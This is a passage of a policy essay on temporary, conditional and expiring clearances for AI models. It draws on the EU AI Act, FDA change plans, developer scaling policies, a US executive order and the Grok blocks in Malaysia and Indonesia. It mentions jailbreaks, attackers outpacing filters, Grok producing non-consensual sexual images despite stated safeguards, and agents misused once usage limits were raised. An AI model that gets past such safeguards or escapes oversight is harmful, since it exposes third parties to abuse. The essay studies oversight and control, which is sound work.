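Conditions work well for changes the developer makes itself. GPT-4o's sycophantic update was a new version, so a clearance tied to the old version would have ended when OpenAI released the update. The same kind of clearance would have stayed in force during the fault that sent some Claude users to the wrong servers in 2025, because the version stayed the same and few people would have thought to make server settings a condition.

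Attackers can become too skilled for a filter, or a cheaper harness can bring an old model's ability over a threshold, without any event to mark the change. An expiry date makes someone check for such changes. It is a poor defence against sudden problems, however. A clearance renewed for six months in January still has five months left when a universal jailbreak appears in February, so the developer also needs the power to withdraw a clearance immediately.

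Most systems face all of these changes, so it makes sense to combine the three kinds. An expiry date has little effect unless the restriction returns by default when renewal is late. But if a hospital relies on a system to sort urgent cases, switching it off because an evaluator missed a deadline could hurt patients. Restoring human review of the system's decisions would be safer than stopping the service.

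### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly works as a conditional clearance. Before selling a system for a high-risk use such as hiring or credit scoring, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a later change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance, or any change to the purpose it was assessed for. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

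When an outside body carries out the assessment, its certificate also lapses. The limit is five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and four years for other high-risk uses, and renewal requires a reassessment. The outside body can suspend or withdraw the certificate sooner. Most providers in the four-year group assess themselves, however, so they have no certificate to expire. Four years is also a long time in this field. A certificate issued on the day ChatGPT came out would have run until November 2026. (These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.)

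The Act's rules on modification contain no test for deciding whether a safeguard, such as human oversight, is still needed. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. In its first assessment, a provider could perhaps describe how a restriction would end, such as by moving from checking every decision to checking a sample after a year, so that the change wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The provider would still have to show that the remaining oversight was enough, and the Act doesn't specify how much evidence that takes.

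General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude come under separate rules. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which asks them to report to the EU's AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect triggers for re-evaluation. A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include new tools, further training, changed use, serious incidents and evidence that the original evaluations didn't reflect reality. If the company is making the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it makes the change.

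The code makes clearance partly temporary for a company's most capable models by requiring the company to update its reports on them at least every six months. A company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. The first exemption is questionable, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as attackers learn. The company must still react if it notices the increased danger, but it has no deadline for checking.

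To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the reference model, or only negligibly higher, on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company may then do without outside evaluators. The reference model must have gone through the full process itself or have been on sale before the code appeared. This limits bio-creep because a company can't rely on a chain of models, each compared only with the one before. But quick benchmarks can miss important differences, as Anthropic discovered with its two candidate versions of Mythos 5.

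Most of the code's triggers are signs that risk has grown or that the old evidence was weak. No comparable trigger prompts a company to review a safeguard it suspects is ineffective, and the code's only standard for removing one is the general requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for approving changes in advance. Congress authorised it in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A device maker submits a plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The protocol would specify the test data and the minimum accuracy. If the new version passes,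 the company can install it without seeking approval again, but a significant change outside the plan generally requires a new application.

The FDA also guards against gradual decline from one product to the next. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device on the grounds that it is equivalent to this one, the agency compares it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed under the plan. The original clearance has no expiry date. Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The company could therefore plan to make its stroke software more accurate, but it would usually need a new application to let the software work without a doctor. The guidance on these plans doesn't set a standard of evidence for removing the doctor.

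Among developers' own policies, Anthropic's comes closest to periodic renewal. The July 2026 edition requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover all its public models and be no more than 30 days out of date when published. Releasing a model significantly more capable than those already analysed requires a separate analysis. Each report must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk and disclose noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report, including temporary lapses.

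However, a late or unfavourable report has no automatic consequence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what happens to the models. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change to a safeguard doesn't significantly increase risk. This is the closest the policy comes to a rule for relaxing safeguards, but it doesn't specify what evidence the company needs.

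GovAI welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still depend largely on self-reporting, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The terms can also change between renewals. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and can adopt another with only its board's approval, after consulting the trust.

The US government's main rule is the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for models that score above a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Developers who take part give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose with officials.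 According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can then remain the only users, and no condition for opening the model to everyone else. It also doesn't explain how a model would lose its designation after equally capable ones became common. The agencies may have dealt with these points in the framework. An official confirmed in August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on September 10, so a developer's customers couldn't know what would end a limited release.

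### Restricting a model after release

Every temporary clearance depends on someone being able to restore the restriction. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can prepare to do this. Three of its five tools restrict who can use the model, what they can use it for, and its functions or abilities, as developers already do at release. The other two are limiting how often people can use the model and shutting it down.

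A developer can combine restrictions to suit the danger. Filtering outputs might stop the spread of weapon designs, while limiting the frequency of use would slow someone mass-producing false news stories.

O'Brien and his colleagues adapted the four stages of this process from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. During preparation, the developer chooses triggers, decides who has authority to restrict the model and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on it. It then monitors the model and passes worrying cases to those people. If they decide to restrict the model, the developer does so and informs customers and regulators. In the last stage, it repairs the fault, restores the service and works out what to do differently.

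In a hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests after a long period of safe use. AI agents, which the old limit had forced to stop after a few minutes, become practical. Journalists then discover that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the people responsible and adding new restrictions and tracking, then raises the limit again.

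The safe period provided hardly any evidence about these agents, because the limit had kept them from running for long. The company has a better reason to lift the limit the second time, because it has added other protections. But the story includes no test of whether those protections would stop a new group of attackers, and the company would need that evidence.

Developers may hesitate to use these tools. Customers who have built products on a model suffer when it changes, the developer loses money and reputation, and less careful rivals can take its business. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend writing the possibility of restrictions into contracts and giving a dedicated team clear thresholds for action. Their proposal doesn't cover open-source models.

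### Grok's return in Malaysia and Indonesia

Indonesia blocked Grok, the social network X's chatbot, on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day, because users had been getting it to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after its communications regulator announced that X had introduced additional safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X sent the communications ministry a letter describing its measures. Indonesian officials said the clearance was conditional and warned that they would block Grok again if they found further violations.

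Both governments kept monitoring the service but set no date on which access would lapse. That was reasonable in one respect, since abusive images on a public network are often visible and a national block can be restored quickly. But victims can't undo the spread of a fake image, so blocking Grok again, even quickly, would mainly protect people whom users hadn't yet targeted.

The evidence for restoring access came largely from X. In late January, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people, sometimes after the reporters had told it that the person didn't consent. X may have used different settings in Asia, so this doesn't prove that Malaysia or Indonesia decided wrongly, but it does suggest that testing a company's safeguards is more reliable than reading its description of them. The ministries could have had testers in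 their own countries send Grok several hundred requests before restoring access and again a few weeks later, and then published the results.

When the US government withdrew its export controls on Fable 5, it likewise attached commitments and kept the right to reimpose the controls. All three decisions are standing clearances with conditions, so access continues even if officials move on to other matters and nobody checks whether the company has kept its commitments.

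### A certificate that expires

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme. An AI system would need a digital certificate for each use in each country, with an expiry date and any conditions, such as extra record-keeping or a human veto. Regulators could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the system's approved scope, or the discovery that the evidence was wrong. Hospitals and insurers could check the certificate's status automatically.

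A certificate would cover the whole arrangement, including the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it and the means of shutting it down. If a company removed the supervisors, the certificate would presumably no longer apply. This is useful because it would stop the company from treating a result obtained under supervision as permission to run the system unsupervised.

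A system receives a score from 0 to 100 on each of five measures: risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. It can get a certificate only if every score reaches its own threshold, so a high auditability score can't make up for a low control score. In safety-critical uses, the bottom of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold. A small set of tests produces a wide margin, so a system with few tests would often fail, which gives the developer a reason to do more testing.

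The proposal has serious weaknesses. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet under his formula a system passes when that score is high. Taken literally, this would make it easier for a more dangerous system to pass. He presumably means a safety score, but the formula is the proposal's central rule. He reports no trial of it, and he relies on standard tests for qualities, such as alignment, that evaluators still don't know how to measure reliably.

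Saparning also expects too much from cryptography. Each piece of evidence would have a digital fingerprint, so anyone could detect later changes. He argues that this would expose fake audits, but an audit that was false from the start would have a valid fingerprint. Similarly, he expects a system that drifts out of compliance to lose its authorisation automatically, but that can happen only after someone has measured the drift.

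Enforcement would depend mainly on insurers, who would refuse to cover systems without a certificate. This could work for ordinary accidents, which insurers can price from experience. It would be much less effective against a rare catastrophe whose cost exceeds anything an insurer or developer could pay. Saparning also lists profits from indispensable certificates as an advantage. A certifier paid this way would want repeat customers, so it might require renewals that add little or grant ones it should refuse.

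### Weighing a temporary lift

Whether a temporary lift is worthwhile depends on how likely the restriction is to be needed and how much harm would occur before it came back. A simple rule is to lift the restriction for W weeks if

(1 − p) · b · W > p · (h · d + L)

Here p is the chance that the restriction is still needed, b is the weekly benefit of lifting it, and h is the weekly harm of lifting it if it is still needed. In that case, the restriction returns after d weeks, and L is any additional harm that restoring it can't undo. The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected harm.

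Suppose p is 5%, b is 1, W is 26 weeks, h is 20 and L is zero. If the developer can restore the restriction within two weeks, the expected benefit of lifting it is 0.95 × 1 × 26 = 24.7, which is much larger than the expected harm of 0.05 × 20 × 2 = 2. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the harm continues for all 26 weeks, and L might be 1,000. The expected harm is then 0.05 × (520 + 1,000) = 76, which is larger than the expected benefit.

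All of these figures are invented, so the comparison between cases is more informative than any single total. Rearranging the formula gives the highest value of p at which lifting still breaks even:

p = bW / (bW + hd + L)

| Case | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Highest p at which lifting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, restored after 2 weeks | 24.7 | 2 | 39% |
| Hosted, but nobody notices for 26 weeks | 24.7 | 26 | 4.8% |
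| Parameters published | 24.7 | 76 | 1.7% |

In the middle case, the developer could restore the restriction in an afternoon, but lifting it is still the worse choice because nobody notices the problem. The delay d includes the time to detect harm, agree on a response and restore the restriction. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for many of its contractors for about 11 months. A developer that can't detect a failure sooner than that shouldn't count on reversing its decision quickly.

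The formula treats benefits and harms as if the same people received them, although customers may gain while strangers bear the risk. It also uses a single figure for weekly harm, so a low average could hide a small chance of disaster. It omits the value of the evidence that lifting a restriction can produce for the next decision. It doesn't compare lifting the restriction with narrowing it or waiving it for some users, which might secure most of the benefit with less danger. With an open-weight model, the harm also continues after the 26 weeks end.

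If the developer can always restore the restriction after two weeks, the formula also wrongly favours a clearance that never expires, because a longer W adds benefit but no harm. The formula keeps p fixed, but each additional week of drift could make the restriction necessary.

To choose an expiry date, suppose drift makes the restriction necessary again with probability r each week, and only a renewal test would reveal it. Each test costs c. Over W weeks, the chance of such a change is about rW, and on average it goes unnoticed for half the period, or W/2 weeks. Adding the cost of the test and dividing by W gives an average weekly cost of

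c/W + rhW/2

This is lowest when W = √(2c/(rh)). If a test costs as much as one week's benefit (c = 1), r is 1 in 1,000 and h is 20, the best period is 10 weeks. If monitoring catches three quarters of the harmful changes immediately, r effectively falls to a quarter, and the best period doubles to 20 weeks. These numbers are invented too, but the formula shows why better monitoring can justify longer clearances and greater potential harm calls for shorter ones.

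### Who has to prove what

Nobody knows the true value of p, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers have it, a restriction stays until they show that it is unnecessary, but if those who imposed the restriction have it, the restriction ends unless they show that it is needed.

Developers should provide the evidence because they have the model, its test results and the records of its use. They also profit from releasing it, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic accepts a version of this principle. It recommends that all AI developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Ideally, third parties would judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

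This burden can become impossible to meet. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still couldn't say how much risk the model posed. If an official can always ask for one more experiment, a temporary restriction becomes permanent. Developers should therefore have to meet a standard written beforehand, with evidence they could realistically collect.

One argument for putting the burden on those who restrict a model is that people lose access to it, including security teams that could use it to repair software. Officials also have reasons to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack that follows a release but will rarely hear about a flaw that nobody found in time. They may also hold secret evidence, which a developer can't answer. In June, Anthropic could publicly dispute Amazon's findings, but not the evaluations that the government kept secret.

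Governments can also abuse this power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that, under secret rules, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of this administration, but the danger doesn't depend on which party is in power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, similarly warned that the order could let the government act against companies it is in conflict with.

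The Center for American Progress still thinks that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies go to court and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the decision. Bills pending in early December differ on whether the company or the government would have to act first. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

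OpenAI accepted government-controlled access for the GPT-5.6 preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company objected to making such control the long-term default, partly because it would keep the best tools from defenders and partners abroad.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported. This is consistent with its objection to a list of approved users, because a test can end with a result, while a list can stay in place indefinitely unless somebody has to justify it. OpenAI stands to gain from both positions, since it earns more from a wide release and can afford tests that might stop a smaller competitor. Its argument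 about defenders is strongest for small companies and foreign partners, because the government can put the largest American companies on the list.

One fair way to assign the burden of proof would be by how easily someone could reverse a mistake. In the invented example, lifting a restriction on a well-monitored service is worthwhile unless the chance that the restriction is needed exceeds 39%. An official who wants to keep the restriction should have to show that the chance is at least that high. For published parameters the threshold is only 1.7%, and it makes sense for the developer to show that the chance is lower. The government could impose an emergency restriction on weaker evidence, provided that the restriction lapsed after a few weeks unless the government defended it in court. The court could examine secret evidence in private.

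Any such arrangement depends on having enough testers. Commenting on OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every major release. If the agency falls behind, a rule that requires its approval would block models because of a staff shortage, and a rule that grants approval automatically after a deadline would let them out before testing is finished. A rule for missed deadlines could instead follow the same division as the burden of proof. A hosted service with good monitoring could open or stay open, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to wait.
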